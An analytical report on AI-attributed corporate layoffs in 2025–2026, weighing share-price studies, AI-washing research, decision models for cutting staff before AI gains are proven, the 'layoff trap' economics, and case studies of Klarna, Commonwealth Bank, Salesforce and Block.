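The pattern has other possible explanations. A company that borrows heavily to build AI data centres would also show rising debt and interest costs, and might lay people off as a financing cut to cover the expense. Companies also often announce layoffs with their quarterly results. If 25% of them reported bad results at the same time and their shares fell 8% because of that, the average fall across all the companies would be 2% even if investors ignored the layoffs.

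Investors might also sell because they believe a company's claim about AI. If AI can do the work of a software company's engineers, the company's customers may soon be able to write the software themselves.

Goldman's result is good evidence that by late 2025 a favourable explanation for layoffs no longer guaranteed a rise in share price, but weaker evidence that investors disbelieved such explanations. Testing whether citing AI helped would require comparing companies that cited it with similar companies that gave less flattering reasons. The larger fall after layoffs attributed to "restructuring" is only a hint that it helped, since that word can also cover automation.

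### CNBC's count of 23 companies

In May 2026 CNBC looked at 23 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. Briefs (2026), a business newsletter, reports that 13 of them (56%) were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May, and that these 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. Nike was down about 35%, Salesforce 32% and the freelance marketplace Fiverr 54%.

These figures sound much worse than Goldman's, but they are weaker evidence about layoffs. If every share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more of 23 would fall about one time in three. The 25% also covers only the companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

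The count covers the whole period since each announcement, which for Salesforce was more than eight months, and much else happened to these companies in that time. Nike cut nearly 800 jobs, far too few to explain the loss of a third of its value. The count also doesn't subtract the movement of the market, so it doesn't give abnormal returns. Subtracting it would probably make the companies look worse, because the market was reaching record highs. It would still be unfair to blame the layoffs for the shortfall, since weak businesses are more likely to cut staff.

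### The Pittsburgh study

Ma and his colleagues analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US listed companies over five years. The average share-price reaction was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the layoffs. Their earlier research had found that announcing an AI investment did not consistently raise a company's share price either.

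The average reaction is more informative than the finding that more than half the reactions were negative or near zero. Even if layoffs had no effect, about half the shares would fall by chance and some of the rest would barely rise. If individual shares typically move by about 4% for other reasons around such an announcement, 200 announcements are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.6 percentage points. An average gain of 2% or 3% would therefore have been detectable. Ma's article does not give the number of layoffs among the announcements or the number of days the researchers counted, so the true margin could be wider.

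Ma suggests that the muted reaction reflects hidden costs of the layoffs. Investors may also have already expected the cuts. When the press has reported for weeks that a company is about to dismiss thousands of people, the announcement may hardly move the share price, because prices respond only to news.

The researchers also found that AI investment announcements and AI-attributed cuts became more frequent together. Some companies had begun dismissing people before they invested, to free up capital. Ma reads this as a deliberate strategy. That is true of at least the companies that cut jobs to fund AI, but the overall correlation is weak evidence for Ma's reading. Almost everything connected with AI grew over those five years, so the two counts would have risen together even if the companies that invested were not the ones that cut jobs.

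### Executives' optimism and employees' mood

The Pittsburgh team also rated the tone of executives' remarks about AI in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts, and of employees' remarks about AI found among millions of Glassdoor reviews. They compared both with productivity, which they calculated from the companies' financial reports. The resulting database covers more than 3,200 firms and also tracks hiring, retention and pay for people with AI skills, according to *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, a Miami Herald interview with Ma.

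Executives were consistently optimistic about AI, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. Employees were much more negative about AI than about their employers in general, and their comments about job security were by far the most critical. They also complained of poor training and leadership on AI, and doubted that AI helped. When a company announced AI-attributed layoffs, its employees' sentiment towards AI fell sharply.

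Ma concludes that such layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the technology and cancel its gains. The argument is plausible, but the findings support some of its steps much better than others.

The result for executives may be weak evidence about their judgement. If nearly every chief executive is upbeat, optimism varies too little between companies to explain why some are more productive. An investor would also learn almost nothing from an optimistic call.

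The link between employees' mood and productivity could run in either direction. Suppose one company's AI system works well and another's invents answers that staff have to correct. Employees at the first company will be more productive and like AI better, both because their system is better. Profitable companies can also afford to train more and lay off fewer people. To show that mood affects productivity, researchers would need something that changes only mood, such as a job guarantee given to some of a company's offices and not others.

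The evidence that layoffs worsen employees' mood is stronger, since the drop follows the announcement. But the mood was getting worse almost everywhere. Glassdoor's economists found that 81% of reviews mentioning AI were positive in 2019 and only 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. A before-and-after comparison at any company would therefore tend to show a fall, and the right test is whether the mood fell more steeply than at similar companies that did not cut jobs. Former employees can also post on Glassdoor, so some of the drop may come from people who lost their jobs, whose mood can't slow down the work of those who stayed.

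Reviews that mention AI are also scarce. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes a separate analysis that found 4,278 Glassdoor reviews discussing AI at S&P 500 companies between January 2024 and June 2026, or about nine per company. For most companies, a few angry reviews after a layoff would change the average a lot.

Layoffs probably make employees more hostile to AI. No one yet knows whether that hostility costs a company more than the layoffs save in wages, and it can't be determined from the share prices or the reviews.

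### How Chinese investors treated talk about AI

Two 2026 studies of companies listed in mainland China examine AI washing, meaning exaggerated claims about investment in AI. Neither covers layoffs, but both follow companies for years, so they can show whether such claims lose their value.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) studied about 2,300 companies outside finance and software from 2018 to mid-2025. It scored each company's AI talk by how often its reports and investor presentations used any of 142 terms. The score was raised if the charts beside the text were only decorative, which an AI model judged on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's judgements agreed fairly well with those of human readers on 500 documents. The study also built an index of activity from three measures: the share of new patents that were for inventions, growth in software and similar assets relative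 to revenue, and the share of pay going to technical research staff.

They labelled a company as AI washing if its AI talk was in the top 30% of its industry but its AI activity over the next four quarters was no better than the industry median. 12.4% of their observations met this definition. The figure would be 15% if talk were unrelated to activity, so heavy talkers were somewhat more likely than others to be above the median. But when a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not go on to invest more.

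From three days before quarterly results to three days after, a company whose talk score was one standard deviation higher had an abnormal return about 1.3 percentage points higher. Over 180 days, this advantage disappeared. Returns over that period were almost 5 points higher for each standard deviation of activity, while among the companies labelled as washing, more talk went with returns about 7 points lower. Wen and Guo cite a 2025 study of US companies by Li with a similar pattern, in which talk raised returns around earnings announcements but only real activity predicted higher returns over the next 180 trading days.

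The later fall in Wen and Guo's study may have a simpler cause than investors discovering the exaggeration. They decide whether a company was washing partly by how much it invested over the following year. A company that runs into trouble that year will cut its investment and so be labeled as washing, and its shares will fall because of the trouble. The activity index also measures research in general, so a factory that buys excellent AI software but patents nothing would score badly. The paper is also inconsistent about timing, placing the early premium within three to six months in one passage and within days in another.

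Other results make exaggeration a more believable explanation. Long-term funds reduced their holdings in the AI-washing companies, while short-term investors bought more of the companies that talked most about AI. In earlier years, the AI-washing companies had also mentioned blockchain and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) unusually often, with no sign that either became part of their business. They seem to follow whatever investors are excited about.

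*Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how lenders respond to AI washing. Using data from 2015 to 2024, it estimates how much a company would normally say about AI in its annual report, given its AI patents, industry and other characteristics, and counts anything above that as AI washing. If similar companies with the same patents mention AI 20 times and one mentions it 50 times, the excess is 30.

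Companies that exaggerated their AI claims had borrowed more cheaply than others. In 2021 the Chinese government's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, and Xu and colleagues argue that lenders then began to check such claims more carefully. After the plan, borrowing costs at the exaggerating companies rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies, or 125,000 to 193,000 yuan a year on a debt of 100 million yuan. The increase is modest but noticeable compared with the sample's average borrowing cost of 1.69%.

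The companies that exaggerated still paid slightly less than others on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Lenders had stopped rewarding the talk but had not begun to punish it, as the signalling argument predicts once lenders learn to expect empty claims. Much else changed in China after 2021, including a property crisis that may have affected some borrowers more than others, so the plan may not explain the whole change. Counting patents also misclassifies companies that use AI without inventing any. But Xu and colleagues found that companies with high excess talk were more likely to break regulations later, so the measure does seem to identify some dishonest companies.

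### What managers expect and what investors have paid for

Ma writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise their company's value. In China, and in the US study that Wen and Guo cite, investors rewarded talk about AI briefly and actual AI activity for longer. However, US investors have not rewarded AI-attributed layoffs on average, and there is no good evidence that such layoffs raise share prices later.

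Part of the difference may come from which cases managers remember. An average of zero can include many large gains and losses, and a 20% jump in one morning gets far more attention than a dozen shares that didn't move. A chief executive who decides to cut jobs after reading about Block is relying on the most favourable example available.

Managers may also be comparing AI with the explanation they would otherwise have to give, and no study here directly measures how differently investors respond to the two. Researchers could show professional investors the same company and layoff, randomly vary whether the announcement blames AI, weak demand or nothing, and ask what the shares are worth. If investors valued the company more highly when it blamed AI, the excuse would make financial sense even though the shares usually fail to rise. If the valuations were the same, managers would be taking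 legal risks and upsetting their staff without raising the company's valuation.

In Wen and Guo's data, the premium for talk appeared within days and had disappeared by 180 days. An executive who plans to sell some shares next week could gain a good deal from it, while a pension fund that holds its shares for ten years gains nothing.

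## Can it be sound to cut staff before the gains are proven?

Cutting staff before the gains are proven can be sound if the firm is very confident that AI can do the work or has no cheap way to find out first. There are serious reasons to move early. AI systems became much more capable during 2026, so a firm that waits for full proof may be judging a system that is already out of date. Earlier technologies often repaid their buyers only after several years. A company may also have to remove layers of management before AI can help it much, and it has to fund the AI somehow.

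### How confident a firm needs to be

Take a firm that is thinking of giving some of its posts to an AI system. The figures here are invented and in thousands of dollars per post. If AI can do the work, cutting the post gains 120 in the first year. If it can't, the firm loses 180 through severance pay, rehiring and lost output. With *p* as the probability that AI can do the work, the average result of cutting now is:

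*120p − 180(1 − p) = 300p − 180*

This is zero when *p* is 60%, so below that the firm loses money on average.

The firm could also run a six-month trial first. Suppose the trial is free and always gives the right answer. If AI works, the firm cuts the post after the trial and gains half of the first year's savings, or 60. If AI fails, the firm keeps its staff and loses nothing. The trial is therefore worth 60*p* on average, and cutting now is better only when *p* is above 75%.

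| Chance that AI can do the work | Average gain from cutting now | Average gain from a free trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | 30 |
| 60% | 0 | 36 |
| 70% | 30 | 42 |
| 75% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 90 | 54 |

A firm that is 70% sure would make money on average by cutting now, but it would make more by testing first.

Counting savings over three years instead of one does not strengthen the case for skipping the trial. Success is then worth 360 to a firm that cuts now and 300 to one that runs the trial first. The break-even chance of success for cutting now falls from 60% to 33%, but cutting now still beats the trial only if the chance of success is above 75%. Large future gains are a good reason to pursue AI but not to skip the trial, because skipping it gains only six months of savings and risks a loss of 180.

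An expensive trial lowers the threshold for cutting now. If the trial costs $30,000 per post, cutting now is the better choice when the chance that the automation works is above 62.5%. The cost per post depends heavily on the size of the firm, because much of the work of setting up a trial is the same for 20 posts as for 1,000. A $600,000 trial costs $30,000 per post for a firm with 20 posts at stake but only $600 for a firm with 1,000, whose threshold stays at almost 75%. The large companies that announce most of the cuts therefore have the weakest case for skipping a trial.

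A fast-moving rival matters more. Suppose that if AI works, a rival that has already cut its costs takes customers worth 60 per post during the six-month trial. The trial then gains nothing even when AI works, and cutting now is the better choice if the chance that AI works is above 60%. If the rival would take 100, the threshold falls to 53%, and cutting can be better than waiting even if it loses money on average. But the rival's AI may also fail. If the firm that kept its staff then picks up customers worth 60 per post, the 60% threshold rises to 67%.

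Rapid progress in AI is a weaker argument for cutting staff early than it seems. A firm may believe that AI can't do the work in March but will by September. If it cuts staff in March, nobody does the work in between. It could instead keep its staff and repeat the trial in September with a better system.

### Gains that arrive late

The best-known economic argument for patience is the productivity J-curve, named after a line that dips before it rises. Companies that adopt a major new technology also have to invest in new processes, skills and software, which national accounts measure poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) showed that statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later.

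For example, suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured output per employee falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. A year later all 100 are back at their usual work and make 120 units a day. Productivity seems to have risen by a third, from 90 to 120, but the true improvement is 20%, from the original 100.

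Such effects can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together, would be 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the hidden investments behind computer hardware and software were counted. In a working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found that AI's effects on measured productivity were still small but growing.

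The J-curve is a good argument for continuing to invest when early results disappoint, but not for early layoffs. If the company in the example dismissed the ten people who were redesigning the work, measured output per employee would recover at once, because 90 people would be making 90 units. But the company would lose the 20% gain.

The closest evidence on firms that shed staff early comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. It found significant productivity losses at first, followed by gains. The losses were more than a measurement error, since factories that adopted AI built up unfinished goods, bought robots and shed labour while they adjusted. The abstract of an earlier version reports that profitability also fell in the short run. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't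 plug-and-play" and that the change is hardest for established firms.

Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average. This average overstates the bet's prospects at the start because it leaves out firms that failed along the way. The study also doesn't show that cutting staff caused the later growth, and it covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT.

A firm whose AI doesn't work will have disappointing early results, just like a firm whose gains are delayed. Delayed gains "cannot be assumed whenever performance is initially weak", according to *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026). A manager who uses the J-curve as a defence should say when the gains will arrive, because without a date no result could count against that defence.

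Brynjolfsson thinks the rise in productivity has begun. In a February 2026 article, he put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the country was entering a "harvest phase", according to The Decoder, which notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. He also conceded in the article that productivity figures are volatile and that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth, as Slashdot reports. Even if he is right, a national average doesn't show whether a particular company's claims department can manage with fewer staff.

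### Fewer layers and the cost of AI

A firm can't always test a reorganisation by adding AI to its existing structure. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that tasks without AI help can become bottlenecks, or even take longer, if the firm hasn't redesigned the work around them. A team that writes code twice as fast gains little if three managers must still approve every change, so a trial inside the old structure would understate what AI could do. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of flat and lean firms, also links the gains from AI to how much a firm changes its organisation.

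This is the most persuasive reason to act before the gains are proven, but it supports removing particular approval steps, not cutting a percentage of the whole payroll. A firm can also reorganise one office or product line first and compare it with the others. It also needs people to carry out the redesign. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a company that ordered its developers to double their output, cites research in which raising expectations without giving staff time to build skills undermined the expected gains.

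Cutting staff to pay for AI can also be sound, but only if the money earns more in AI than it did in wages. If a post costs $150,000 a year and brings in $170,000, the same $150,000 spent on AI has to bring in more than $170,000. Companies that build AI infrastructure face very large bills. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of its increased investment in AI, according to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times.

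Most firms that merely use AI don't need to cut staff to pay for it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report in *AI, productivity, and work* that AI spending per employee is low, and that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller American firms and 54% at large ones. A firm that pays a few dollars a month per employee for AI can't plausibly need to dismiss a tenth of its staff to afford it.

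### The layoff trap

Competition could produce a wave of job cuts even if no firm copied another or lied about its reasons. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models how this would happen, and its central idea is that employees are also customers.

Suppose ten identical firms make up an industry. The figures are again invented:

1. A task costs $100 in wages, and AI can do it for $40, so a firm saves $60 by automating it.
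2. The displaced worker finds other income worth half the lost wage, and workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by $40.
3. The ten firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses $4 and its rivals lose $36.
4. Fitting AI into the work gets harder as a firm goes on. Automating the first tasks costs almost nothing extra, and the cost rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks automated.

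Each firm gains $56 from automating a task, before the cost of fitting AI in, so it stops when that cost reaches $56, at 56% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $40 of lost sales and stop at 20%. In general, with a saving *s*, a loss of sales *ℓ*, *N* firms and a cost that rises at rate *k* (here 100), the shares of tasks automated are:

*each firm deciding alone = (s − ℓ/N)/k*

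*all firms deciding together = (s − ℓ)/k*

The table shows each firm's profit per task compared with an industry in which nobody automates.

| Situation | Profit of the one firm | Profit of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten automate 20% | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |
| One automates 56%, nine automate 20% | +$8.48 | +$0.56 |
| One automates 20%, nine automate 56% | −$10.96 | −$3.04 |
| All ten automate 56% | −$4.48 | −$4.48 |

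All the firms end up worse off than if none had automated, and workers lose income too. Yet no firm gains by holding back, because it earns more at 56% than at 20% whatever its rivals do.

A firm in an informational cascade follows others because their choices seem to contain evidence, whereas firms in the layoff trap would make the same cuts even if they couldn't see one another. Ten competitors that cut staff in the same spring may therefore be responding to the same cost savings. However, the model assumes that AI can already do the tasks at a known price. It explains why firms might make too many cuts when the savings are proven, but it doesn't justify dismissing people before a firm knows whether the system works.

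The trap gets worse with more competitors, because each bears a smaller part of the lost sales. It also gets worse as AI improves. If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, each firm hopes to take customers from the others, but they can't all succeed.

Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on rivals, $36 in the example. Each firm would then gain only $20 from automating a task and would stop at 20%. They argue that no other remedy they examined would fully correct the problem. A universal basic income would not change each firm's decision, because it would add the same amount to sales whether or not that firm automated. A tax on profits would not change the decision either. Severance pay, retraining and giving workers shares would narrow the gap without closing it.

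### Objections to the trap

The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they recover 90% of their income instead of half, firms automate 59% of tasks when deciding alone and 52% when deciding together, so the problem is much smaller. If their new jobs pay better than the old ones, firms automate too little.

The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that the United States creates about 5 million jobs a month and destroys about 4.8 million, and that AI will be one more change of this kind. These figures are good evidence that the economy can absorb many dismissed people, but they don't show what those people will earn. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that people displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

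The cuts so far are also far too small to set off the trap. The cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 amount to about 0.09% of American jobs, and Falk and Tsoukalas themselves present the trap as requiring much more displacement than has occurred.

Another difficulty is that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. Albrecht raises this objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* against a different account of AI layoffs and collapsing demand, but it applies here too. Falk and Tsoukalas count sales in dollars, and they accept that this understates what consumers gain from cheaper goods. The economist Raghuram Rajan adds in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) that lower prices could raise sales enough to create jobs.

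The money a firm saves on wages also goes to someone, and who receives it can affect total consumption. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices and wages adjust freely. In the model, automation lowers consumption when a few people own the gains and low-skilled workers struggle to retrain. It raises consumption when ownership is broad and productivity gains are strong. A rough comparison with American data put the United States too near the boundary between these outcomes to show which applies. Bayraktar also chose many of the figures to illustrate possibilities rather than estimating them.

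*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) keeps the link between wages and sales but reaches a different conclusion about what firms should do. In its model, every firm already uses AI and chooses between a full team that works with it and a smaller team that leaves most of the work to it. The full team earns more on each sale but costs the same each month, however much the firm sells.

Suppose a design firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and its payroll is $30,000 a month. With a small team it keeps 70 cents, and its payroll is $10,000. On monthly sales of $120,000, the firm earns $78,000 with the full team and $74,000 with the small one. On sales of $80,000, it earns $42,000 with the full team and $46,000 with the small one. A firm therefore does better to keep its team if it expects other firms to keep theirs, and to cut if it expects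 other firms' layoffs to shrink the market. Either outcome can last, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams.

Firms' expectations of job cuts can then bring those cuts about. When Jack Dorsey cut Block's staff, he predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". Sahm replied in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026) that Block is not representative of American businesses and that it had other options. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model his prediction would change nothing, but in Banerjee and Wang's it could do damage if enough firms believed it.

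The two models also imply different remedies. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, until the teams have recovered. No one has yet tested either model against data on layoffs, so neither is a solid basis for a tax.

Other writers agree that the problem exists but dispute the remedy. John Ganz, in the newsletter Unpopular Front, finds the tax too mild and wants public coordination of investment. He compares the trap to the economist James Crotty's idea that firms invest because they fear rivals will do so first. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, would exempt firms from the tax if they shared the gains through shorter hours, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

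Rajan suggests a low tax on tokens, the units of text that AI systems process. It would be easier to collect than a tax on automated tasks, but it would fall equally on AI that replaces people and AI that helps them. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the US already taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% and software and equipment at 5%, so some firms may automate work that people would do as cheaply before tax.

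### Leaving posts unfilled

A firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Suppose it has 1,000 support staff, of whom 150 leave each year, and it wants to cut 100 posts. A hiring freeze would do this in eight months without any dismissals.

In the earlier example, a freeze that empties the posts evenly over eight months would gain about 80 per post in the first year if AI works. If AI fails, the firm pays no severance but has to recruit again and loses some output. If these cost 40, the freeze beats the free trial when the chance of success is above 67%, and cutting now beats the freeze only above 78%. Between those two figures, leaving posts empty is the best of the three options.

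Hiring less is probably also more common than laying people off. British executives expected to shrink their firms mainly this way, and the American evidence on young workers suggests the same pattern. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, said in the Financial Times article that companies had "got away with not hiring at the usual rate" because staff could do a little more with AI. She did not find the big layoff announcements credible. Rajan reports that many large companies are still running pilots and postponing decisions about hiring and firing.

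The wider figures are consistent with this. US job postings in July 2026 were 2.8% lower than a year earlier and British ones 12.6% lower, while redundancies in both countries were not unusually high. But a weak economy can also reduce postings, and the same article cites a paper in which the heaviest users of AI hired 10% more workers than before. No one has counted the posts that firms left empty because of AI.

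A freeze has drawbacks that the example leaves out. People leave from the wrong departments, and good employees can often find new jobs most easily. A freeze also hurts people looking for their first job. It can be based only on a guess about AI, although a wrong guess is much easier to correct than after layoffs. It is also a poor signal to investors, because a company that quietly stops hiring has little to announce.

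### Telling a sound bet from an unfounded one

Outsiders rarely know how confident a firm was. They can look at whether it behaved as a firm with good reasons would.

The most useful evidence is a forecast with a date and a figure that the firm wrote down before the cut. "By December the system will settle 60% of claims with no more errors than our clerks" can be proved wrong, whereas "AI will transform our operations" is too vague to test. If the date passes without the gain and managers simply choose a later one, the decision to cut was probably unfounded, or they have stopped caring whether it was sound.

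A firm that didn't run a trial should also be able to explain why. A small company whose rival had already cut its prices might have a good reason, but a large company with thousands of similar jobs, steady sales and no sign of losing customers would struggle to find one. If the firm did run a trial, the cuts should match the tasks the trial covered.

A firm's spending after the cut is also evidence of whether it can expect a J-curve, because the later gains depend on training and redesigned work. A firm that cuts its training budget along with its staff is saving money but has little reason to expect those gains.

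A careful firm will also limit what it loses if it is wrong. It might cut in stages, keep some experienced staff who could run the work by hand, or offer dismissed employees first refusal if the posts return. These precautions cost money, so a firm that only wants an excuse for layoffs has little reason to pay for them. But an honest firm may also skip them if it is running out of cash and has to make all its cuts at once.

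## What happened later at firms that cut staff and credited AI?

The outcomes vary widely. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cut, while Klarna kept shrinking after newspapers reported that it had resumed hiring people. By mid-2026, Salesforce had shown no public sign of rebuilding the support team it had nearly halved. Qantas won't make its first changes until 2027, and outsiders still can't tell how much work AI took over at Block and Amazon.

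| Company | Announcement | AI system credited | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | February 2024: AI does the work of 700 customer service agents | Assistant built with OpenAI | Headcount kept falling; a small pilot hired freelance agents |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 2025: 45 customer service posts cut | Voice bot that answers calls | The bank reversed the cut |
| Salesforce | September 2025: support staff down from 9,000 to about 5,000 | Its own AI agents | No public reversal by mid-2026 |
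| Amazon | October 2025 and January 2026: 30,000 jobs cut | None in particular | No public reversal by mid-2026; explanation changed |
| Block | February 2026: more than 4,000 of about 10,000 jobs cut | Goose and other in-house tools | Explanation reportedly changed by December |
| Qantas | November 2026: about 850 jobs affected | None yet | First changes due by mid-2027 |

### Klarna

Klarna has published more figures about its AI than the other five companies. In February 2024 it said that its assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. CX Dive (2025) reports that by November 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was crediting the assistant with doing the work of 853 agents and saving $60 million.

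Most of those agents probably weren't Klarna employees. In May 2025, outside firms still supplied "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used for customer service, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna had laid off 700 of its own employees in 2022, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that those layoffs were unrelated to the assistant, which did not yet exist.

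Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* puts it at about 2,907 in 2025 and attributes the fall to a hiring freeze and ordinary departures. Siemiatkowski said about 20% of staff left each year. At that rate, a company of 5,527 that replaced nobody for two years would end up with about 3,540. CX Dive reports that Klarna also laid off service staff in 2024, but departures alone could explain nearly all of the fall by the end of that year.

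Klarna seems to have stopped hiring before it had results from its AI assistant. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the company said it had hired nobody for a year, so the freeze began about two months before Klarna announced what the assistant could do. The company also had other reasons to save money. Investors valued it at $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion a year later, and Fortune (2024) reports that it faced steep losses at the start of 2023.

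In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, resulting in "lower quality", and that he wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna's new recruitment drive consisted of two freelance agents in a pilot, though many newspapers took his remarks as an admission that the AI had failed. In the same interview, he said he expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents.

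A week later Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the headlines were wrong. He said the assistant was handling 1.3 million enquiries a month, work that had once taken about 800 people. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that it resolved a chat in two minutes on average, compared with eleven for a person.

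These comparisons favor the assistant because it gets the easy questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it repeated Klarna's help pages and quickly passed him on to a person. Human agents then handle the difficult cases, which take longer and leave more customers unhappy no matter who answers. To compare the two fairly, Klarna would have to randomly assign similar questions to both.

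The assistant's share of the work also seems to have stopped growing. It handled two-thirds of chats in both its first month and May 2025. Its workload rose 22%, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853, and the value of purchases through Klarna grew by about 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. So the assistant probably handled more enquiries mainly because Klarna had more business.

Klarna said in 2025 that its customer service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% since early 2023 (Finextra, 2025). But Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows that spending on customer service and operations rose by 18% in a year, from $48 million to $57 million, the same rate as purchases. In both years Klarna spent between 15 and 16 cents on this for every $100 of purchases. Most of the saving therefore came early, and a year of much better AI models did not visibly add to it. This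 spending is an imperfect measure of customer service costs because it includes operations, and because customers with a Klarna card or bank account may ask harder questions than people who have only used Klarna to buy something.

Kate Leggett of Forrester told CX Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She wondered how much of the claimed saving was good presentation ahead of its stock market listing in September 2025. Klarna's favourite measure, revenue per employee, had reached $1.4 million by May 2026, about four times the 2022 level, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. That measure deserves suspicion because contractors don't count as employees, and Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes yearly site audits of the firms that supply its customer service staff.

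Klarna's share price and profit are poor evidence of what its chatbot achieved, because lending, marketing and competition affect both far more. Its shares closed at $13.63 in mid-November 2026, down from $40 at the listing, but its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was $21 million, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026). Klarna had forecast $5 million to $15 million.

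There is fairly good evidence that AI took over customer service work at Klarna, mostly from contractors, so this is close to a demonstrated cut. The shrinking of the company as a whole looks more like an anticipatory cut combined with cost-cutting after its valuation collapsed.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The clearest reversal was at Commonwealth Bank, which cut 45 customer service posts in 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* (Abdel-Fattah, 2026), a paper from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, reports that calls went up. Staff had to work overtime and managers answered phones. The bank then reversed the decision, admitting that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the posts had not been redundant.

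Even if the bank's own figure had been right, it would hardly have justified the cut. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 posts cut, or nine per working day. Unless the calls were very long, one person could answer several times that many.

This was an anticipatory cut, although it looked like a demonstrated one. The bank had a working bot and had measured how many calls it diverted, but it only assumed that the remaining calls would need 45 fewer people. The mistake was easy to correct because the cut was small. The case is strong evidence that the bank checked too little before it acted, but weak evidence about what voice bots can do, since a better assessment of the same bot might have led to a smaller cut that lasted.

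### Salesforce

Salesforce has the strongest case that AI made a large staff cut possible. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had helped reduce the support team from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that AI agents were handling about half of customers' conversations. These figures are consistent, because handling the other half at the old pace would take 4,500 people. With 5,000, each person has about 10% fewer conversations, which leaves some extra time for harder ones. Salesforce could also name the system, the task and the people who used to do it, which Block did not do in its letter to shareholders.

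Not all of the 4,000 job cuts were dismissals, though. Salesforce said at the time that it had stopped filling support engineer vacancies and had moved hundreds of people into other jobs.

The main reason for doubt is that Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits. Success in its own support team helps advertise them, so it has more to gain from a good story than a bank or an airline would. Benioff's figures come only from the company, and AI can end a conversation without solving the problem, since the customer may give up or come back the next day.

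Later events are modest evidence in Salesforce's favour. Abdel-Fattah found no documented reversal of the cuts by July 2026, and considered reports that the company was adding workers elsewhere too vague to count. Businesses depend on Salesforce's software every day, so if half the support team could not cope, customers would probably have complained loudly within ten months.

### Block and Amazon

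The public record does not show whether AI explains the job cuts at Block. Jack Dorsey credited AI tools in February, but the company was already restructuring, and by December he was reportedly blaming a slow chain of command. A breakdown of the cuts by role would help to choose between his two explanations, because managers should have lost the most jobs if the chain of command was the problem, and engineers if coding tools replaced their work.

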